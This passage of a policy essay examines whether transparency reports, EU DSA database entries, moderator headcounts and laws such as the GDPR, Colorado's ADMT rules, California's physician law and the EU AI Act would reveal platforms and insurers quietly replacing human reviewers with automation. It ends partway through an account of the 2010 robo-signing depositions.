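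At first each platform chose its own format, which made reports hard to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a common machine-readable template, and platforms had to collect data for it from 1 July 2025. The first reports in the new format covered July to December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Inside Global Tech explains that platforms have two months after each reporting period to publish.

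Both channels should show when software replaces people. If moderators used to decide half of a platform's removals and a language model now decides nearly all of them, the share of entries marked "fully automated" should jump, and the number of moderators should eventually drop.

Platforms file a statement only when they restrict something, so the database by design omits decisions to leave content up. If software replaces the people who reviewed users' reports of threats, the database will not show that change for the reports the software dismisses.

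### The first audits

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They then compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports.

Meta's reported figures on automated moderation were hard to reconcile with its database entries. It reported that between April and September 2023 it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content on Facebook, 94% of the total, and 75.1 million on Instagram, 98% of the total. But in the database, it marked 99% of Facebook's entries and 93% of Instagram's as automatically detected and partially automated, and none for either platform as fully automated.

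Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the accuracy of its automated systems, but they disagree with that reading, since no person takes part in the removal itself. Their objection seems right, because if checking a sample of past decisions made every decision partly human, an insurer whose staff reviewed one claim in a thousand could call all of its claim decisions partly human.

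X reported automating 74% of its roughly 2 million actions against accounts, but marked every database entry as involving no automation. It also filed only 466,000 statements in the 100 days, although its report listed 2.05 million actions in 54 days. TikTok reported that 45% of its content removals, excluding advertisements, were automated, but the figure in its database entries was 95%. The periods covered by the two sources only partly overlapped, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

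Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements from the first four months and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. They also found that human involvement takes time. For example, the median delay was more than 30 days when TikTok dealt with content in France that software hadn't detected.

Comparing the date a user created an item with the date the platform acted on it gives outsiders a rough way to check the automation field. X claimed that people made all its decisions, but also that it acted on every item the day it was created. It is very unlikely that both claims are true. The method catches only careless false entries, though, because platforms supply the dates too. It also can't reveal rubber-stamping, because entries show the day of a decision but not how long a moderator spent on it.

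Outsiders also can't review a decision themselves to see whether it was right, because the database entries don't link to the content. They can use the database to count moderation decisions, but not to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch.

### After the common template

Two years later, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the exercise with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and the first reports in the common format. The most basic test was whether the two channels contained the same number of actions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the counts were:

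| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Meta's counts in the report and the database now agree fairly well. For YouTube, the report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database, so a change in the database could easily reflect a change in which actions YouTube chose to file.

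The automation field had improved much less. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated, which roughly matches its reports. X still marked nearly everything as manual. Pinterest marked 99% of its entries as partially automated, with no automatic detection, but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. Meta still marked no entries as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation.

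Suppose a moderator at Meta used to confirm each removal that software proposed, and a second AI model now does it instead. If Meta kept marking these removals as partially automated, its entries would look the same as before. The label also covers removals that a moderator confirms without looking at the item. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to define the three levels of automation more precisely. That would help, but only a separate field for whether a person examined the item before the decision would show whether human review had stopped.

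#### Error rates that measure something else

The new template also requires platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall, the equivalent of a human reviewer's catch rate, is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

Facebook reported that its software had an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, which means it missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules. These figures are compatible because nearly all posts are harmless. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules and the software misses 48% of those, it is still right about more than 99.99% of posts, so readers can't tell from the accuracy alone how many violations it misses.

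YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Its software's performance probably doesn't differ that much between the two, so YouTube may well have defined recall differently in the two files. Three platforms broke down their figures by country, although the template asks for languages, and Pinterest gave no such breakdown.

None of these figures measures the human reviewers' performance. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, describes regular audits of random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers, but Meta published an error indicator only for the algorithms. If the template also required the reviewers' results, the public could see if their catch rate fell.

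Meta's indicator is the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This share was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram, but for ordinary posts on Facebook it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is lower than the rate for any language, presumably because it also includes huge numbers of actions against accounts. A low reversal rate can also mean that mistakes went unnoticed. The rate in Irish was 6.3%, but Meta listed no Irish-speaking reviewers.

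### Why the database's total misleads

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 43% of decisions were fully automated, based on 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. It would be a mistake to track this percentage as a measure of how much human review is left in Europe.

Most of the statements come from services other than social media. In the first 100 days, Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements, and the eight social media platforms together filed 23.8%. Shopping sites probably still dominate, since prohibited products and missing consumer information are among the three most common violations. If the eight social media platforms filed as many statements in this period as in the second half of 2025, they accounted for about a sixth of the total.

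If those platforms raised their fully automated share from 50% to 80% in six months, it would be a major change for their users, but the overall figure would rise by only five percentage points. A large shopping site could offset that rise by changing how it labels deleted listings.

Looking at one platform at a time avoids this problem, but the mix of violations can still mislead. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts. The share varied widely by type:

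| Reason for removal | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

If spam had halved, the overall automated share would have dropped to 76%, and human review would have seemed to expand even though no moderator did anything differently. Something like this may have happened between 2023 and 2025, when the reported share fell from 94% to 81%. The bottom rows are a better guide because people still handled most removals for bullying and violent threats in early 2025. A jump in the automated share from 15% to 60% in those categories would be strong evidence that software had taken over work people used to do.

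The number of decisions involving people is also more useful than the percentage. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. The percentage rose by only 0.3 points, but the number of removals that involved a person fell about 12%, from roughly 6.9 million to 6.1 million.

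Comparisons with earlier periods are harder because TikTok changed what it counted. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. The total for the next six months was four times as high, but it included comments for the first time. A change in definition can hide a withdrawal of human review, or make it look as if one has happened, even if nobody means to mislead.

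### Counting the moderators

The number of moderators is a more concrete signal than the automation field, because a headcount leaves less room for interpretation than a label like "partially automated". Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok's count for the EU rose slightly from 6,287 in late 2023 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had fallen 41% to 3,738, a figure anyone in Europe can look up.

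Moderator counts broken down by language can show cuts that don't appear in the total. In the first half of 2024, TikTok's numbers of English, French and German moderators fell, but its total rose because the company added moderators who weren't assigned to any language. These moderators can judge a nude photograph as well as anyone, but they may not be able to judge a sarcastic post in German.

Headcounts also depend heavily on who counts as a moderator. Meta's earliest DSA figure, for April to September 2023, was 1,362, while the rows of its table for the first half of 2025 add up to 7,932. Meta surely didn't hire that many people while it was automating. About two-thirds of the later figure consists of Spanish and Portuguese reviewers, whose teams also handle content from outside Europe. In its report for the second half of 2025, YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a particular language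 and didn't explain who they were. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Papaevangelou and Votta therefore caution against comparing platforms, and the same caution applies to comparing one platform's figures over time unless its counting rules stay fixed.

Even an accurate headcount can't show how much reviewing takes place. Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million statements in the second half of 2025, when Meta had about 7,700 moderators for the EU. If each moderator worked 900 hours in those six months, they could have spent 105 seconds on every restriction, yet Meta's reports describe most removals as automatic. A headcount can still disprove a promise of human review if the staff is far too small to keep it.

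### Would the record have exposed Meta's change?

Meta's replacement of moderators with language models in 2026 is a good test because the figures, the company's announcements and the press reports all have dates.

| When it became public | What became public |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta mentions in a voluntary report that it is testing more advanced AI for enforcement |
| By March 2026 | About 7,700 moderators for the EU |
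| 19 March 2026 | Meta announces the change, without figures for the remaining human review |
| 25 June 2026 | The Financial Times reports that language models have replaced half of human review requests |
| End of August 2026 | About 5,900 moderators for the EU |
| 25 November 2026 | The Guardian publishes employees' accounts of shrunken teams |
| End of February 2027 | Next DSA report due |

Social Media Today (2026) reported the fall from 7,700 to 5,900, a 23% drop in one reporting period. The report came five months after Meta's announcement and two months after the Financial Times's story, so someone relying on the DSA reports would have learned of the change late. But it came almost three months before the Guardian's story, so someone who had read the August figures would have had good reason to believe the employees.

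The previous report contained no warning, because a drop from 7,932 to about 7,700 is only 3% and could come from counting bilingual reviewers differently. Headcount also doesn't closely track the amount of moderation. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. Meta's number of moderators hardly changed between the two halves of that year.

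The 23% fall in headcount doesn't prove by itself that AI took over the work. Reports of bullying on Facebook fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of hate speech by about 19%, which may have left moderators with less to do. But reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38%. Given the announcement and the leaked figures, replacement by AI is the most likely explanation for at least a large part of the fall.

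One sentence in Meta's 2025 report may turn out to be more useful than the tables. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Meta stated that it processed all of these notices "using manual review", applying the original human decision to duplicates. It received about 654,000 such notices about Facebook from users in those six months. This commitment is precise enough that if Meta gives the work to a language model, it will have to remove the sentence or publish a false one. A reader could spot the removal in a few minutes by comparing the text of two reports. Snapchat made a similar statement about notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities recognise for their expertise in illegal content.

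Meta's voluntary reports are becoming somewhat less useful for this purpose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that they would appear twice a year from 2026 instead of quarterly. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) added that the company would use AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is. This may improve the estimates, but they will be too low if the measuring AI and the moderating AI miss the same kinds of violations.

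### What disclosure detects, and how late

The DSA's record can reveal falling coverage and, in principle, AI taking over the reviewers' work, but not rubber-stamping.

If a platform dismisses half its moderators on 1 July, the public may not learn of it from the six-monthly reports until the end of February, eight months later, whereas a dismissal one day earlier should be public by the end of August. Averaging adds to the delay. If a platform raises its fully automated share from 50% to 90% on 1 May, the average for January to June is only 63%, and the full change doesn't appear until the following February, ten months after it happened.

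The database could reveal a withdrawal of human review much faster. Platforms must file statements "without undue delay", and in late 2025 LinkedIn and Snapchat filed them on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. Anyone can download the entries and chart a platform's automated share each week, just as an insurer could chart its override rate to watch for a fall. If a platform labels its decisions honestly, a sudden replacement of moderators would probably show up within a month or two, but it might never show up at Meta, which marks nothing as fully automated.

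Platforms can distort the record by choosing convenient labels or changing their definitions. Outright lying is riskier, because the DSA provides for independent audits and breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The public can also check the record at little cost. All the studies described here used free data, and small academic teams found contradictions in what the platforms had published. Making such checks possible is an achievement of the law, although the entries could be much more informative.

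### Insurers and banks

No comparable public record appears to exist for health insurers. In the United States, insurers that sell plans through the federal marketplace report how many claims they refuse. From 2026, a federal rule requires many insurers to publish each year how often they approve or refuse requests to authorize treatment in advance, and how quickly they decide. An unusually high refusal rate or very fast decisions might prompt questions, but these figures don't show whether a doctor reviewed each case. The figures on advance requests also wouldn't have covered Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, which came after treatment.

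Banking has a closer equivalent in mortgage lending. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most American lenders must report each mortgage application and its outcome, and the government publishes the data with personal details removed. Since 2018 the records have named any automated underwriting system the lender used to evaluate the application. Regulators, but not the public, also receive the system's recommendation. They can compare it with the lender's decision to calculate how often lenders depart from the software, which is close to an override rate. They still can't tell whether a loan officer who agreed with the software had read the file.

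Banks' decisions about suspicious transactions have no public record of this kind. A detailed record could help criminals, but totals such as the number of alerts and the share that an employee investigated would not. At U.S. Bancorp, outsiders with just those two numbers could have seen that the alerts stayed within what the staff could handle, but not what the caps excluded.

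## What the law requires as proof that a person decided

An insurer that publishes nothing about its reviewers may still have to prove to a regulator or a court that a person decided a claim. Laws in Europe and the United States describe real human review in similar terms. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider more than the software's answer. The laws differ much more in what evidence the insurer must keep and in whether anyone finds out when its reviewers stop examining claims.

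Suppose the imaginary insurer sells home and health policies in all the places discussed here. Its software proposes a decision on every claim, and a member of staff has to approve each refusal. This used to take ten minutes. Over two years, the time fell by about 16% a month until it reached ten seconds:

| Months since the decline began | Time spent on each refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes |
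| 6 | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 12 | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| 18 | 28 seconds |
| 24 | 10 seconds |

Staff still approve every refusal, so review coverage has stayed at 100%. If the insurer refuses 20,000 claims a year, the time spent reviewing them has fallen from about 3,300 hours a year to 56.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

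Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. Europe's data protection authorities warned in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

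#### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the credit agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender wouldn't know how it worked.

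The judgment gives more weight to a score's actual effect than to who formally made the final decision. This helps customers, because they can point to a pattern across thousands of cases without proving what an employee did in any one of them. But the Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and it didn't examine how carefully loan officers worked. Frequent agreement, like a low override rate, could come from careful review or from rubber-stamping.

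#### Uber

Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam to find out how the company had reached its decisions. Uber replied that its staff had investigated. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had shown too little about what its staff had done and how qualified they were. The appeal court described the human involvement as not much more than symbolic.

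Uber had to support its claim that people made the decisions, and naming a team of reviewers was not enough. If our insurer had logged which documents its clerks opened and for how long, it could have used those records to defend a refusal from two years ago, but the same records would prove the customer's case for a refusal made last week.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber let software deactivate accounts without meaningful human involvement and did not tell drivers it was making automated decisions about them. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, so the regulator acted after the harm had happened.

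#### What the insurer would have to keep

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but it does not specify which records prove human review or how long to keep them. The 2018 guidelines recommend that organisations record in an impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. If our insurer did this two years ago, its assessment describes a ten-minute review. The insurer must revisit the assessment when the risk changes, but it normally has no duty to publish it or send it to a regulator.

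By the end of the two years, the insurer's refusals are probably solely automated in the legal sense. The insurer must then tell customers this and give them meaningful information about how the software reaches its decisions. Customers can also ask whether the insurer makes automated decisions, but if it still believes, or prefers to believe, that its staff decide, it will say no. The customer then has to persuade a regulator or a court to look at the records.

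### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on solely automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Organisations applying this test must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

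The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or list what a reviewer must read. The government can specify by regulation, without a new Act, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

British law now allows solely automated decisions more freely than EU law does. An organisation can usually make such decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

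For home insurance, our insurer could lawfully stop having clerks approve refusals, as long as it told its customers and offered these safeguards. This may discourage quiet withdrawal, because a company that can automate openly has less reason to pay people to click "approve". For health claims, however, the insurer would generally need the customer's explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest if no person were meaningfully involved, so it has a strong reason to insist that a ten-second review is meaningful.

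The gradual decline also makes it unclear when the insurer's legal duties change. Few people would object to three and a half minutes for a simple claim, but ten seconds would be hard to defend. The change comes somewhere in between, and nothing happens on that day to prompt anyone to check. The insurer makes the first assessment itself, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, may hear of the problem only if a customer complains.

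### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in specifying what evidence shows that a person decided. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The attorney general adopted detailed rules under it on 19 November 2026, effective 1 January 2027.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central provision. If software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the output is presumed to have influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Here is how our insurer would fare if the rules covered its claims:

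| Evidence that helps rebut the presumption | Two years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer independently examined substantial information besides the AI output | Clerks read the policy and the invoices | Clerks have no time to open them |
| The reviewer had the time reasonably necessary | Ten minutes | Ten seconds |
| The reviewer had authority to conduct their own review | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer had expertise in the subject | Yes | Yes, but with less practice |
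| The organisation made a decision that differed from the AI output | Regularly | Rarely |

A job description could satisfy the requirements in the third and fourth rows throughout the decline in human review. The first two rows are much more useful for detecting that decline because they concern what happened in a particular case. The requirement in the last row is as easy to fake as an override target.

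In the rules' hiring example, a manager can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence that they interviewed the candidates and read their work samples in addition to seeing their AI scores. They can't rebut it if they simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

#### How time became part of the test

The attorney general's first draft, in August, offered two versions of the test. According to Byte Back (2026), the second would be easier for organisations to satisfy, and the attorney general chose that one. In Ogletree's summary of the draft, the second version covered the reviewer's information, authority and understanding, but not their time. The adopted rules include time, which is an improvement because the clerks at our insurer have the same authority as two years ago but 98% less time.

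Businesses objected to an interim draft in October that applied the presumption whenever the outcome was consistent with the AI output. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool, which could make companies question paying for review at all.

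The objection makes a fair point that the trigger is ambiguous, as it is in *SCHUFA*. But the organisation can resolve the ambiguity by keeping evidence of the review, and it is far better placed to do so than the customer. The objection would be much stronger if careful reviewers could not rebut the presumption.

Crenshaw also asked the attorney general to confirm that tools applying preset rules, such as fixed cut-offs, fall outside the law. That exemption would help an insurer that described its software the way Cigna described the system behind its 1.2-second refusals.

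#### What happens if the insurer can't rebut it

If an insurer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers its software, but the failure itself isn't a violation. The insurer must then notify customers that it uses the software, explain each refusal within 30 days, and offer "meaningful human review" to customers who ask for it, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Colorado therefore allows clerks to approve refusals in ten seconds, as long as the insurer meets these duties.

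This limits how much the evidence rules can reveal. An insurer's records of its reviewers' time will show the decline in review time, but the insurer needs to keep them only if it wants to escape the law. One that accepts from the start that the law applies doesn't have to prove how long its clerks spend on ordinary refusals.

When a customer asks for a review, the statute requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, have training and authority, and not default to the software's output. A ten-second review would fail the first and last of these requirements, which Crenshaw omitted in describing the statute as requiring only a trained person with the authority to override. The adopted rules give the organisation 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist", as Staney reports. The ban on AI assistance is a rare rule aimed directly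 at software taking over the reviewer's work.

It helps only people who ask, though. If customers challenged refusals as rarely as YouTube's users appealed removals in 2020, about 3% of refusals would get a careful review.

The explanations that customers receive might not alert them either. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required organisations to describe the role of any human reviewers. One of its sample notices states that an employee reviewed the decision, but not how. Our insurer could have sent that sentence in both the first month and the last. The draft also prohibited misleading notices, but a customer would have to find out that the review took ten seconds before they could argue that "reviewed" was misleading.

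#### Records, exemptions and enforcement

For at least three years after each decision, organisations must keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance. The statute gives software version numbers and change logs as examples, but doesn't mention review times. If our insurer did record review times, three years would be long enough to capture their whole decline.

Companies that develop the software must also tell organisations about updates likely to affect its output, including changes to default settings, and can't dismiss them as routine maintenance. This would help the insurer notice that its software had changed, but nobody has to tell customers that the insurer's clerks now work sixty times as fast.

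Most of this wouldn't apply to our insurer's claims. The statute treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It also largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers. It doesn't cover content moderation or anti-money-laundering controls. The rules would mainly affect the insurer when it uses AI to hire people.

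Colorado's earlier, broader AI law, which never took effect, would have required impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general about risks of discrimination. The new statute dropped all of these, according to Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act*. Those documents might have given an official a reason to ask how human review worked before anyone complained.

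Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first fiscal year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the attorney general's office is unlikely to find many ten-second reviews without a tip.

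The AI company xAI challenged the earlier law, and a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general, the National Law Review reported. The new statute removed much of what xAI had objected to, but the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's law on physicians' decisions

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It lets health insurers use AI to help assess whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

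Unlike Colorado, California requires this review for every such refusal, whether or not the patient asks for it. Software can still approve care by itself, which seems sensible because fast approvals rarely harm patients. The law also covers reviews done after treatment.

At our insurer, only licensed professionals could lawfully approve health refusals on medical grounds. If one of them now spends ten seconds on a refusal, they could hardly consider the patient's history unless it was extremely short. The insurer is therefore probably breaking the law, whereas in Colorado it might only have come within the law's scope.

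The law requires the insurer to describe in its written policies how the AI tool is used and overseen, review the tool's performance periodically, and let the regulator inspect the tool. But it doesn't require the insurer to record how long physicians spend on refusals or which documents they open, and a physician's signature on a denial doesn't show whether the review took ten seconds or ten minutes.

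Inspections give the law some chance of working before a lawsuit. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most health plans in the state, must survey each plan's medical operations at least every three years. If inspectors asked for review times, they could find the decline without waiting for a patient to be harmed. The written policies alone would not reveal it, because they would still describe careful review. Many people insured through a large employer are outside this system, because federal law largely exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules.

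#### California's privacy rules

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when a business uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

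These regulations cover lending but not insurance. A lender whose loan officers' review declined as our clerks' did would eventually fail the second part of the test. It would then have to give applicants a notice before using the software that describes, among other things, people's role in the decision. An honest notice would reveal the withdrawal of human review to every new applicant. But as in Britain, the notice depends on the lender deciding that its own review no longer counts.

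### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, whereas the GDPR restricts certain decisions. High-risk systems include software that assesses creditworthiness and software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software for insurance claims in general. Our insurer's health insurance pricing software would be covered, but its claims software probably wouldn't be.

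The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on this list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

#### Oversight

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

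Suppose the insurer's underwriters approve prices proposed by AI, and their review times fall as the clerks' did. They would still be competent, trained and able to change a price, and the insurer could produce certificates for all of this. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act doesn't say how much. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should meet the oversight requirement or how anyone will enforce it. The Act does provide for fines, but the complaint is reasonable when applied to review time.

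#### Logs

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. These logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system, so they focus on what the software does. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must also identify the people who verified the results. The Act doesn't require logs for insurance or credit systems to identify those people or record review times.

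Developers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although other laws can require longer. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial regulation already requires.

Six months of logs may be too short to show a slow decline, even if an insurer records every review time. An inspector who arrived at the end of the two years with only the last six months of logs would see review times fall from 28 seconds to 10. Although that looks bad, the inspector might conclude that reviews had always been quick, because the ten-minute reviews would have disappeared from the logs 18 months earlier. Keeping monthly summaries for several years would preserve evidence of the decline at little cost and without storing much personal data.

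#### The impact assessment

The Act's most promising provision for revealing a withdrawal of human review is a required assessment of AI's effects on people's fundamental rights. An insurer must complete one before first using AI to price life or health insurance. The assessment must describe how the insurer will carry out human oversight, and the insurer must notify a national authority of the results. If the description goes out of date, the insurer must update it.

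An insurer that had written "an underwriter spends about ten minutes on each price" would soon have to correct its assessment as human review declined. But it could instead write "an underwriter approves each price", which would remain true throughout. The Act also doesn't clearly require the insurer to send the authority each updated assessment.

### Who has to be told

None of these laws requires an insurer to announce simply that its reviewers now spend less time on each case:

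| Law | Evidence the organisation must keep | Who must learn of a decline in review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whatever demonstrates compliance | Customers, once decisions are solely automated |
| UK data protection law | Whatever demonstrates compliance | Customers, once human involvement is no longer meaningful |
| Colorado's statute and rules | Records demonstrating compliance, for three years | Nobody, though customers must learn that software influenced a refusal |
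| California's physician law | Written policies on using and overseeing the AI tool | Nobody, though the regulator may inspect |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Nobody clearly, though the insurer must update its impact assessment |

In the first two rows, the duty to tell customers begins only when the insurer's review is already too poor to count, and the insurer is the first to judge whether that has happened. The managers who would have to admit it are often the ones who allowed the decline. A manager who hears each month that review has become a little more efficient may also sincerely believe that it still takes place.

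A duty to report at fixed intervals, like the Digital Services Act's six-monthly moderator counts, avoids this problem. A legislator could require insurers to report typical review times to their regulator on a similar schedule, or to notify it whenever the typical time falls to half its level when the insurer made its review commitment. Our insurer would have reached that point after about four months, when its clerks were still spending five minutes on each refusal.

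Such a report wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because better software can save clerks a lot of time by finding the right page of a policy. But it would give the regulator a reason to ask for the results of tests with planted errors while clerks were still giving most refusals some attention.

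## What auditors, supervisors, courts, appeals and insiders find

Some people can look behind an insurer's public statements without waiting for it to report anything. A supervisor can demand records, a lawyer can question a clerk under oath, and an appeals body can decide a case again. They see different parts of the review process, and most of them arrive late:

| Who looks | What they can see | When they usually arrive |
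|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Any record they think to ask for | At the next examination, often a year or more away |
| Auditor | Whatever the audited rules cover | Once a year, after the period has ended |
| Court | Records and testimony that one side demands | Years later, after somebody has suffered harm |
| Appeals body | One disputed decision at a time | Weeks or months after the decision |
| Employee | Their own team's daily practice | Immediately, but they may never speak |

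### Robo-signing

In many American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose, meaning to take and sell the home of someone who has stopped paying the mortgage. The lender can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the borrower's records. In 2010 the public learned that employees of several large companies had been swearing to these statements without checking the records, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Despite the name, people prepared and signed the documents without using AI.

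Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, a mortgage servicer, which collects payments and handles foreclosures. Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit. Stephan's staff printed it, filled in the blanks and stamped his name on it. After he signed, they took it to a notary, who certified that Stephan had appeared in person and sworn to it, although he hadn't. It then went back to the lawyers for use in court.

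In the Maine District Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he received about 400 documents a day, which is one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour day. He checked the amounts owed against GMAC's computer system, and looked at the borrower's name and whether he himself had authority to sign for that lender. He didn't read the other paragraphs or check whether the loan documents were attached, although he was swearing that a true copy was there.

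ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that the employee never read the foreclosure paperwork. This is slightly unfair, because he did look at the figures and might have caught a wrong balance, though he would have missed a false statement about who owned the loan.

Stephan trusted the lawyers to get the documents right, his staff didn't verify them either, and judges trusted Stephan's oath. His pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy. A colleague had trained him for three days without written materials. He kept no log of what he signed, but about six notaries in his department logged what they notarised. Anyone who had added up a day's entries would have had good reason to doubt that he was reading the affidavits.

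#### How a lawyer exposed it

Stephan's testimony became public because of a case over an $82,000 mortgage in Maine. Thomas Cox, the lawyer for the homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him on 7 June 2010. Cox confronted him with the answers he had given in Florida six months earlier, recorded in the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009).

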